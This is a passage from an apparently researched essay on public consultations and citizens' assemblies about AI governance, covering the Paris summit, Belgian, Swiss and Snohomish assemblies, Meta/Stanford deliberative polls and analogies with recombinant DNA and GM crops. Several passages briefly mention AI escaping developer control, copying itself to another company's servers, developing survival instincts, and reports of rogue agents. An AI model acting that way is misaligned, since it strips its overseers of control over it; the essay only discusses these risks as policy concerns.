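| An initiative to share AI for public-interest uses | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | No thresholds |

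The three matches may not reflect the public's influence. France, the host, already had workstreams on public goods and the labour market, and the environment was one of its main themes, so it could have produced all three results without consulting anybody.

Participants in the citizen consultation asked for a scientific panel, and the United Nations later set up a similar one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This match doesn't show that the consultation influenced the decision, because governments had already agreed to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on 22 September 2024, within a week of the consultation's opening. Some participants also proposed regular reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel, a year after the governments at Bletchley had backed such a report.

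The missing thresholds are more informative because governments had themselves agreed, at Seoul in May 2024, to identify the levels at which the risks from frontier AI would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out that the draft Paris statement contained no thresholds and no plan for developing them. The final text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, did not add them.

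A consultation open to everyone, combined with one for experts, asked for a safeguard against severe risks. The governments dropped it, even though it was an existing commitment. The consultation did not weaken the summit's attention to catastrophe, contrary to what critics of broad participation expect.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, thanked the thousands of participants and said she was glad they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit". She agreed with them in general but took no position on any particular request. She seems to have already made up her mind about the most serious risks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a very critical article, reports that she dismissed existential risks as "science fiction" and that the organisers moved the scientific report on AI safety to a side event.

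### What civil society groups asked for next

The Future Society and its partners held another consultation after the Paris summit. On 11 February 2025, at an official side event, 61 participants proposed ways to fill the remaining gaps. The organisers condensed these proposals into ten measures. Then 44 civil society organisations, think tanks and academic bodies ranked the measures, with first place earning ten points and tenth place earning one.

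In the survey, which began at an AI summit, legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems came first with an average of 7.25 points. Independent audits (6.52) and plans for managing a crisis (5.98) followed. Large projects that use AI for health, climate and education scored 3.77, and protections for sustainability, equity and labour scored 3.57. Holding regular AI summits came last with 3.16.

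The respondents were professionals, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public wants. They are still relevant because civil society groups are often the first outsiders a host admits. This sample ranked measures against uncontrollable systems highest, although people who worry about dilution tend to assume that such groups will push for fairness and jobs at the expense of extreme risks. The sample may have leaned that way from the start, since The Future Society works on advanced AI and helped distribute the survey. The wording also appealed both to people focused on fairness and to those focused on extreme risks, because the red lines covered systems "incompatible with human rights obligations", which could include police facial recognition as well as an AI that copies itself.

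Jeanmaire and colleagues published the ranking in April 2025, ten months before the New Delhi summit. They recommended that India set up technical groups to define red lines and risk thresholds, and create a way to check whether companies and governments had kept their earlier promises. India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" could have taken on this work, but the New Delhi declaration contains no red lines or risk thresholds.

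### A citizens' track at the United Nations

In the November 2023 bulletin on the People's Panel, Davies asked whether the public could have a greater role in setting the agenda of later summits, with safety taken seriously "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term". Davies and three colleagues later proposed a Citizens' Track to try to make this happen.

Under this proposal, communities in many places would learn about AI and discuss it locally, and their conclusions would inform the decisions governments make at global forums. Davies and colleagues also hope that these communities will become allies who press for reform and help carry it out at home. A standing arrangement would not have to start from nothing a few weeks before a summit, as the People's Panel did.

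These aims are in some tension, because a convener looking for allies already has a reform in mind and citizens may not want it. The balance of subjects is also uncertain. Local discussions will probably begin with local matters, such as schools, jobs and a planned data centre. If participants resemble the people in the polls, few will mention loss of human control until somebody else does. Whether the track carried that concern to the United Nations would therefore depend heavily on its briefing material.

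The United Nations held the first meeting of its Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Beforehand, the co-chairs invited written submissions and held consultations online and in person. In a joint submission with PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI, supporters of the Citizens' Track argued that the UN needed to commit to building public participation into the structure of AI governance. Davies writes that the UN has yet to make this commitment, so the Citizens' Track entered the Dialogue as one outside proposal among others.

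An open call for submissions is a form of online consultation, so respondents select themselves, as usual. In practice, it favours organisations whose staff know about the call and have time to answer it. The co-chairs are also free to use what they like from the submissions. The submission was mainly about how to involve citizens, so governments could learn little from it about what citizens would say once involved.

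In a follow-up to their study of the summits, Velasco and colleagues cite the new UN Dialogue and the growing scale of the Paris and New Delhi meetings as signs of wider international engagement. But a citizen of a country that has just joined the talks may have no more say in them than the eleven people in London had at Bletchley.

### Why arriving earlier was not enough

The People's Panel finished two days after governments had agreed their text. The Paris results arrived about nine weeks before the summit, and the UN co-chairs asked for submissions while they were still shaping the Dialogue. Lateness was probably not the main obstacle, because the Paris consultation seems to have done only slightly better than the panel, if at all. Its results went to working groups inside the official process, but those groups already existed, with subjects the host had chosen, and nobody could use the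 consultation to add a new one.

The projects also lacked a mandate, so little depended on what participants said. No government had asked the People's Panel for advice. The French Presidency was a partner in the online consultation, but the organisers promised only to analyse the results and submit them. The UN invited views on the Dialogue but gave no one outside government a share in its decisions.

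Because the host had no duty to reply, it is also unclear how it handled the public's requests. French officials may have considered the request for thresholds and decided that the science wasn't ready, or that too few countries would sign. They may also never have discussed it. The published statement would look the same in either case, so it can't show whether public input counted. If the host had been required to answer each request in writing, it would have had to give a reason for dropping a promise made at Seoul, and critics could have judged that reason.

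After the People's Panel presented its recommendations, Davies asked the audience whether there were any they could commit to championing. This was a sensible question for the people who were there, but they could only offer to help, and the governments that could have changed the Declaration had already left.

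## What do citizens recommend about AI after studying and discussing it?

The public projects around the summits were either small, like the 11-member People's Panel on AI, or involved voting without discussion, like the online consultation before the Paris summit. Several deliberations unconnected to the summits have had more participants or more time. Governments, a university, companies and campaigners convened them to discuss very different questions.

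Belgium's foreign ministry brought together 60 citizens for three weekends between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) published their conclusions in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, gathered 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. They wrote 20 proposals, according to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026).

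In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent three weekends discussing how their county should use AI. Probably 29 of them stayed to the end. That figure appears in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, and in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, while the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives 40. Mehr Demokratie also reports that the group worked for about 40 hours. For 29 people, that makes roughly 1,160 hours in total, which fits the "more than 1,000 hours" in New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* better than the 1,600 hours that 40 people would have worked.

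Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run the largest deliberations, most of them with Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll on chatbots in four countries. The lab later ran a poll on a Colorado law, which it describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, and another with six companies on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. A campaign group called Project Save the World held a five-week inquiry into AI risk. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) contains the results.

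| Convener and date | Question | Sample | Catastrophic risk in the material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta with Stanford, October 2023 | What principles should guide chatbots' dealings with users? | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US; 1,108 controls | Not among the 12 topics | Views on 38 proposals; more people saw AI as positive |
| Belgian foreign ministry, February–April 2024 | How should AI develop in Europe, and what are its risks and opportunities? | 60 | No set briefing; citizens saw 15 current uses of AI and chose the themes | Nine key messages |
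| Stanford, October 2025 | Which rules should govern AI that makes decisions about people? | 202 from across the US and 52 from Colorado; 273 and 67 controls | Not among the listed topics | Individual survey answers, no joint text |
| EPFL, November 2025 | What should politicians and society do about AI? | 40 | In the survey beforehand, but not among the listed subjects of the opening talk | 20 proposals on five issues |
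| Stanford with six companies, November 2025 | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? | 503 in the US and India | Not among the reported topics | Support for low-risk uses, caution about medical and financial ones |
| Civic Genius with county council support, May–June 2026 | How should the county use AI? | 29 or 40 | Not among the listed topics | 35 recommendations |
| Project Save the World, early 2026 | What should be done about the risks of AI? | Not published | Yes, through the warnings of prominent researchers | Nine recommendations, including human control of AI |

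### What citizens asked for

Citizens most often asked for a person to keep the final say. Snohomish residents wanted humans to make all final decisions when the county uses AI. The Swiss assembly summed up its view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on what AI systems may decide on their own. The Belgians wanted people involved throughout processes such as medical diagnoses and loan decisions, not just at the end. They also wanted humans to bear ultimate responsibility in war.

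Participants in the forum on agents reached a similar view about agents acting on their behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

Citizens also wanted oversight of AI. The Snohomish assembly proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff. One member wanted the board to classify each of the county's AI systems by risk and plan the audits. Swiss participants asked for a federal office for AI and an independent audit body. Belgian participants wanted the EU to lead efforts to reach global agreements on AI, citing existing ones on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines. They were surprised that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as low-risk, and wanted lawmakers to move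 them to the high-risk category.

These measures would only partly protect people from catastrophe. Requiring a county official to approve every decision would not protect them from a model that escapes its developer's control in another state. The Swiss wanted a national audit body to check ethics and good practice, though it could later audit dangerous models. Neither the Belgians nor the Swiss asked for tests of the most powerful models before release or for thresholds beyond which development should stop, both of which closed expert meetings have proposed.

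### How the question narrowed the answers

Citizens rarely recommend action on catastrophic risk, possibly because nobody asks them about it. For example, National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient". That wording presupposes that the county will use AI, although some members opposed this when they arrived.

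Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, joined the assembly because she strongly opposed AI. She told KNKX that whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres, the facilitators steered the group back to the set subject. She and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed, after some discussion, to put it in a separate appendix. Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls.

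Youngblood's point was reasonable, because a county council can do little about AI's global energy use. It can do even less about extinction, so the same reasoning would have excluded that topic more firmly. Several members kept returning to data centres and their concern got only an appendix, so a single member worried about runaway AI would probably have got less.

The voting rule narrowed the results further. A recommendation needed 80% support, or 24 of 29 votes, so six opponents could block it. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79%, one vote short if everyone voted. In the Swiss survey, 63% of people were worried about uncontrollable AI. If the same share of members had wanted action on it, a proposal would have received 18 votes, six too few. The organisers listed proposals with between 50% and 80% as having "broad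 support", so the idea would still have reached the council, but with a weaker label.

Company forums are even narrower. The 38 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum covered subjects such as which sources a chatbot should use, whether it should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with it. Meta also chose the forum's four countries. The 2025 forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). The partners in the 2025 forum were Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, most of which sell AI agents or could use them to sell other things.

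Academics and non-profits checked the briefing material for the 2025 forum for balance and accuracy. This guards against one-sided arguments on the questions the forum asks, but the material can still leave out other important issues. For example, a briefing can give good arguments for and against letting an agent book a flight without permission, yet never mention that an agent might copy itself to another company's servers.

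Conveners can have good reason to ask narrow questions. Stanford's poll on the Colorado law dealt with algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment, because those are what the law regulates. A debate on extinction would do little to help legislators improve that law. But when the question is this narrow, readers can't tell from the absence of catastrophic risk in the results whether participants cared about it.

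### When citizens could choose the themes

The Belgian panel is a better test. Belgium's foreign ministry chose AI as the subject, but the citizens chose the themes within it. The organisers began with what the members thought and felt about AI, and asked the guest speakers to respond to that. They avoided opening with a presentation of the main challenges because it would have imposed a framework.

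The citizens picked the topics of work, education, health, climate, democracy and media, Europe's autonomy and position in the world, and defence and security. They discussed weapons that choose targets, cyberattacks and foreign interference in elections. One member wrote a poem that compared AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. Yet none of the nine messages deals with human extinction or an AI that escapes human control. The absence of these risks therefore can't be explained entirely by a question that excluded them.

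Even without a set framework, the process may have helped steer the panel away from more distant dangers, such as a loss of control over AI. The members all started from demonstrations of 15 current uses of AI, in fields such as health, job placement and the media. The organisers also left technical descriptions of how AI works out of the discussions, on the grounds that the citizens' expertise was "social and human". This made it harder for the panel to judge researchers' reasons for fearing a loss of control, which are largely technical. The third of the panel's official questions asked what European leaders should focus on over the next five years, which would also have discouraged talk of more distant dangers.

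In the polls, about one in ten American adults mentions control of AI without prompting. If Belgians are similar, six of the 60 members might have raised it, and they would have struggled to turn it into a theme while spread over several small groups.

The Swiss assembly is harder to explain this way, because its members had all seen the subject in the survey EPFL used to recruit them. Of the 734 residents surveyed, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 65% about loss of privacy, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, 59% about job losses and 50% about biased decisions.

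Respondents also picked up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Data protection received 36.4% of all answers and was chosen by 68% of respondents. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of answers, which by the same ratio means about 40% of respondents chose it. Only about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

If the 40 members resembled the other respondents, about 25 of them were worried about uncontrollable AI and 16 put it among their top two priorities. It is implausible that, by chance, no member shared such a common concern. But the assembly made unemployment one of its five issues and mentioned uncontrolled AI only in the preamble, in the passage on the good servant and bad master.

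The concern probably faded as the members turned worries into proposals. They reduced eight groups of issues to five, gave each one or two objectives, and then wrote concrete proposals for Swiss society and policymakers. Cybercrime remained because a government can create a task force to fight it, which is what the members proposed. It is much less obvious what Switzerland should do about a dangerous model trained in California or Beijing. A speaker who explained options such as an international treaty might have changed the result. Or the members may simply have become less worried, since they left with a more favourable view of AI than they had at the start.

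The convener's influence is easier to see in the proposals on research. The assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. An EPFL professor had given the introductory talk, but this doesn't necessarily mean he pushed the idea, because 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though participants can't easily notice what a convener has left out.

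### Ranking risks for OpenAI in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an earlier exercise that dealt directly with safety, still one of the few attempts to have the public rank catastrophic risk against other concerns. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, the non-profit, which works on public input into technology, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

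Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to "make sure" of in making AI safe for the public. The organisers wrote 92 possible endings, and participants added 44 more that passed moderation, making 136. A website then showed each person two endings at a time and asked which they preferred. The 136 endings form 9,180 possible pairs, too many for anyone to compare them all, but the site could combine everyone's votes.

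Each statement received a score based on its wins and losses. A statement that won 201 of its 300 pairs, for example, would score about 67. The top statement, which scored 67, called for people to understand fully what AI models are and how they work, and described over-reliance on something poorly understood as a huge concern. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. Participants wrote all of the top five statements themselves.

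The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how to deal with risks in general. Misuse came fourth, the highest of the 11 categories of specific risk. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the specific risks, ahead of bias, jobs and the economy, and effects on users' wellbeing.

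When the question was about safety and the list included AI takeover, a representative group of Americans ranked it above several near-term harms. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that the public will always put everyday problems first. But the statement that AI models are dangerous and that governments should regulate them like nuclear weapons scored 35, third from the bottom. Voters may have rejected the claim of danger, the comparison to nuclear weapons or the strictness of the regulation, and a single vote on all three can't show which.

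The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. But its method, which had people choose between pairs of statements, could itself produce that result. For example, three equal groups of voters might fear engineered viruses, biased decisions and job losses respectively, with each group ranking its own fear first, oversight second and the other two fears last. When oversight is paired with job losses, the groups worried about viruses and bias both choose oversight. Oversight beats each of the three fears by two to one in this way and scores 67, although no group ranks it first. Vague statements have the same advantage, and "that it is used to help (not hurt) people" finished fourth.

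The result is still useful. A company or government deciding what to do first may want the option that most people accept, and oversight would help with all three fears. But we can't infer from the ranking that a voter who chose oversight was unworried about any particular danger.

Moderation also shaped the results. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They wanted to find risks that researchers could measure in language models, and this statement gave them nothing to measure, though it clearly answered the question of what would make AI safe.

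The statement about giving up AI altogether was deleted before anyone could vote on it, so the results don't show how popular that view was. Voters could judge the opposite extreme, a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild", which came last with a score of 20. The deleted statement might also have done badly, as the proposal about nuclear weapons did, but in the online consultation before the Paris summit, two proposals for a ban each received more votes for than against.

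The 1,000 participants voted without studying or discussing anything, so their ranking is closer to an opinion poll than to a mini-public. Only six of them joined a discussion with OpenAI. One woman said satellite navigation had left people unable to find their own way, and she feared that AI could similarly weaken independent thinking. Another participant went further, saying that if AI models became better than people at every decision and governments relied on them, people would "lose control over our life". This participant started from an everyday worry about dependence and arrived at roughly the gradual loss of human control that some researchers fear.

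In its response, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation. It listed work already under way, including grants for experiments in public input and a network of outside testers. It did not promise a specific new test or change to its models.

### An inquiry that began with risk

Project Save the World's inquiry in early 2026 gave lay participants the most opportunity to discuss catastrophe. They studied and deliberated for five weeks and agreed on their recommendations by consensus. They "discussed at length" whether developers knew enough to keep AI under human control, and wanted much more attention given to designing AI for human safety. They also supported international red lines that a group had proposed around the UN General Assembly in 2025, with monitoring and penalties for countries that crossed them.

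The participants thought AI development should ideally pause until developers could build in such protections, but they rejected a pause as unrealistic for practical and economic reasons. About six months later, the AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement treated these obstacles as solvable, though the inquiry had largely given up on overcoming them.

The group's recommendations still covered near-term harms. The first was about the water and energy that data centres use, the second was about unemployment, and later ones were about deepfakes and the concentration of power. The group did not agree on whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some members thought publication would spread power more widely, while others accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that it could help someone manipulate dangerous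 viruses.

The inquiry was not a neutral test of what citizens raise unprompted, because the convener had put "risk" in the title and the participants drew on Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are all known for their warnings about AI. Peace Magazine doesn't report how many people took part or how they joined, and people who volunteer for five weeks on AI risk were probably already worried about it. The inquiry shows that laypeople who hear the case for catastrophic risk can raise it alongside everyday problems, but not how many randomly chosen people would.

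Compared with the Belgian and Swiss processes, it also suggests that citizens need someone to introduce catastrophic risk and explain what a government could do about it, not just permission to raise the subject. A one-day assembly in Edinburgh in spring 2026 also suggests this. Its 99 participants, who included officials, academics and finance workers as well as members of the public, discussed what Scottish and British plans for AI would mean in practice. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, they recommended investment in skills and infrastructure, clearer rules for health data and a standing citizens' assembly on AI. Much of this is about adopting AI, as were the plans they discussed.

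### Why deliberation can make people more optimistic

Participants in several of these processes became more positive about AI, which might worry people who want forums to take catastrophic risks seriously. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries.

| Country | Rise in points | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
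| Germany | 4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

Opinions shifted further on the Belgian panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The study had no control group, and the organisers warned against applying the figures to anyone outside the panel.

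Meta's forum did have a control group, but the figures in the table cover only participants and don't subtract any change among the controls. Comparing the two groups is also imperfect, because 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have viewed them more favorably from the start. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, which corrects for differences in enthusiasm only to the extent that they are related to those traits.

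Still, the direction is consistent, and practice may partly explain it. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar tool rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the forum, so many people tried a chatbot for the first time, and most people who try one find that it works fairly well. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a later Meta forum in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa, where participants also used AI tools more afterwards. They were positive about AI agents but wanted control over them.

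The content of the briefing probably also matters. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the lab's associate director Alice Siu said that the shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. At the Harvard talk on extinction in March 2026, newcomers also moved the most, but towards greater concern. The two audiences answered different questions, so this is only a rough comparison, but newcomers may tend to move towards the view presented in the material. The same person could easily come to like chatbots more and fear superintelligent AI more, and a survey that covered only whether AI has a positive impact would not show this.

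Arnesen, Tai and Serban set out to test in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* whether the gains vary by age, gender, education and income, which would help show who is changing their mind. Testing whether deliberation makes people less worried about catastrophe would require a poll with catastrophe on the agenda, a competent speaker for each side, and a control group. None of the polls described here had all three. All of the deliberations finished before the reports of rogue AI agents in late summer 2026, so a new group might start with different views.

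Participants were optimistic about AI but still critical of it. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points during Meta's forum. In Snohomish, a software engineer who used AI every day came to give more weight to its social effects, while a resident who had hoped to "stop everything" came to see its value for translation. Discussion seems to have moved people towards the middle from both sides. That is a problem for anyone with a radical proposal, but a group can still want strict rules.

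By the end, members of the Belgian panel trusted AI more and hardly saw it as a threat to jobs. They still warned of rising unemployment and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining.

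## Did public involvement change the agenda in earlier technology debates?

The citizens who have deliberated on AI so far discussed dangers that may not appear for years, if ever. Debates about earlier technologies have a longer record. In the 1970s, scientists and laypeople considered the same question about genetic engineering within two years of each other, and later research showed which fears were exaggerated. Britain then held public debates on genetically modified (GM) crops, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. In 2014, NASA asked the public how to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth.

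### Asilomar: scientists decide how to proceed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. They often multiplied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to find out whether bacteria would take up genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg called off the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most dangerous kinds of recombinant DNA work until an international conference had assessed the risks.

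According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, the worst fears were of new epidemics and invasive organisms that would crowd out other species. Nobody could estimate how likely either was.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) explained in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the organisers limited attendance to encourage frank discussion. Of the 155 participants they counted, 134 came from research, government or industry and 21 from the news media. Reporters had to promise to publish nothing until the conference ended.

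Participants avoided an all-or-nothing argument about safety by sorting experiments into levels of risk and matching precautions to each level. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the highest required airlocks, showers and exhaust filters. Participants also agreed to develop weakened bacteria and viruses that could barely survive outside a laboratory, and to postpone a few experiments. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson became head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, a few months after the conference.

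The organisers had restricted the meeting to accidents, which left out deliberate misuse. In a letter to the US arms control agency that May, Baltimore (1975) acknowledged that the technique could help create new biological weapons. He wrote that the conference had not discussed this because the organisers were more concerned about the effects of current research on public health, and he asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, covered the technique. Peterson adds that fear of biological warfare had been fading as the United States and the Soviet Union made progress on a ban. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. So a closed meeting of experts, called to discuss a possible catastrophe, did not discuss what was arguably the technology's most dangerous use.

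The organisers also took for granted that the research would resume. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' organisation, sent the conference an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium, but participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited one member of the group, the microbiologist Jonathan Beckwith, but when he could not come, they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* argues that this narrow framing suited self-government by scientists, since only scientists could solve a purely technical problem.

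### Cambridge: residents take up the same question

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. The university needed a building permit from the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. That June a local newspaper put the plan on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard".

Speakers at the public hearings that followed warned of catastrophe. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A residents' group claimed that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion. Distillations' podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), which has recordings of the hearings, includes Vellucci demanding a guarantee of zero risk and proposing a two-year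 ban. The council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), city manager James Sullivan explained how he had picked the board. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were divided and he doubted he could find any without preconceived views. He also rejected a mix of supporters and opponents, because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. His choices included a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor. The board was not a mini-public, because an official chose its members. Sources disagree on whether it had seven, eight or nine members.

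The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 more. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules, which drew on Asilomar, and adding further safeguards. Laboratories had to monitor workers' health and check whether modified organisms escaped, and P3 experiments had to use especially weak bacteria. Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought this last condition strict enough for P4. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also required safety training for workers and seats for technicians on the committees that oversaw the research.

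The biggest addition from public involvement may have been enforcement. The NIH's rules applied only to research it funded, but the Cambridge ordinance also covered privately funded laboratories. At a public forum in Washington that spring, the union official Anthony Mazzocchi said that working people laughed at the idea that a voluntary guideline could contain a contaminant.

The case comes closest to what critics of open forums fear in that it turned a global problem into a local one. Biologists had thought of recombinant DNA as a possible danger to the whole world. The chairman of Harvard's biohazard committee asked why anyone should talk just about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could go anywhere. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci and his allies made it a matter of sewers, crowded streets and neighbours' health. But this local framing let the city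 act, because Massachusetts law allowed towns to prohibit causes of sickness. Any precaution that keeps a microbe out of Cambridge's sewers also protects people in other cities.

The board also set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it described as beyond its charge of judging effects on public health in the city. George Church, a geneticist who was doing recombinant DNA research at Harvard in those years, later complained that people had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse and talked almost entirely about accidents. Lay participation therefore did not add deliberate misuse, which the experts had left out, to the agenda.

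### When anyone could speak

The National Academy of Sciences' forum in Washington in March 1977 had a broader scope. Clergy, ethicists and a union leader were on the programme, and anyone could comment. Members of the public raised cloning, attempts to breed a superior race and the danger that companies would cut corners for profit. Most of these questions were broader than the ones the scientists had set themselves, but they had little effect on the outcome. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, regretted that people turned with relief to safety because it was a "smaller and more handleable subject".

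American debate as a whole had moved the same way. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the period, people at the start of the 1970s argued mainly about engineering human beings. After Asilomar, the debate moved to accidental releases and who should regulate research. Something similar probably happened in the Swiss assembly on AI, where concern about uncontrollable systems faded once members had to write proposals.

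Later experiments suggested that the biologists' worst fears about accidents were exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules. By the time Harvard's laboratory was ready, the university no longer needed it for this work and turned it into offices. That doesn't show the precautions were foolish in 1976, when nobody had the data. They also did little damage to the local industry. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, and the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Many companies preferred a town with clear rules to one where residents might suddenly oppose them.

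### "GM Nation?" and the people who turned up

In 2002 and 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" while considering whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. The government promised to take lay views into account alongside expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). Experts separately reviewed the science and the economics, and researchers ran large field trials to measure the crops' effects on farmland wildlife.

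People's fears included allergies, the spread of modified genes to other plants, and the loss of birds and insects. Some of these harms might be irreversible, but few people thought that GM maize could kill a large part of humanity, so the case can't show whether the public would drop a catastrophic risk from the agenda. It is better evidence of who takes part in an open debate.

The organisers began with workshops where members of the public chose the issues, giving laypeople more control over the agenda than they have had in most deliberations on AI. Participants added questions that the scientific review could not answer, such as whether anyone needed the crops, who would profit from them and whether the government had already decided. On the debate's feedback forms, 93% of respondents agreed they were worried that the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

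About 37,000 people returned those forms, online or after some of the hundreds of local meetings. Anyone could take part, so to find out whether the volunteers were typical, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into GM for themselves, and then met again.

On the open forms, 86% rejected the statement that they would be happy to eat GM food. In the evaluators' own survey of 1,363 people soon afterwards, 36% opposed GM food, 13% favoured it and 39% were neither for nor against. The questions were not identical, so the gap is only a rough guide to self-selection. But if the 86% and the 36% measured the same attitude, opponents would have been about eleven times as likely as everyone else to return a form.

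The recruited groups started out less certain than the volunteers. After two weeks they were more worried about the risks but also readier to see some benefits, and they still did not want farmers to start growing the crops soon. So the public did lean against GM, but the volunteers gave a misleading impression of how strongly. After studying the debate for a year, the evaluators concluded that it had overestimated anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). This was awkward because the debate's official aims included discovering views "particularly at the grass roots level" (quoted in Gaskell, *Science policy and society*, 2004).

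In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize with conditions and opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape. It relied largely on the field trials, in which the beet and rape had harmed wildlife. The public had added concerns about profit and trust to the debate, but the government based its choice of crops more on the experts' question about birds and insects.

### Asteroids: a catastrophe on the programme

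Asteroid defence is a rare case in which laypeople have weighed a global catastrophe of very low probability. An asteroid a kilometre across could kill a large part of humanity, but one that size hits the Earth only about once in half a million years.

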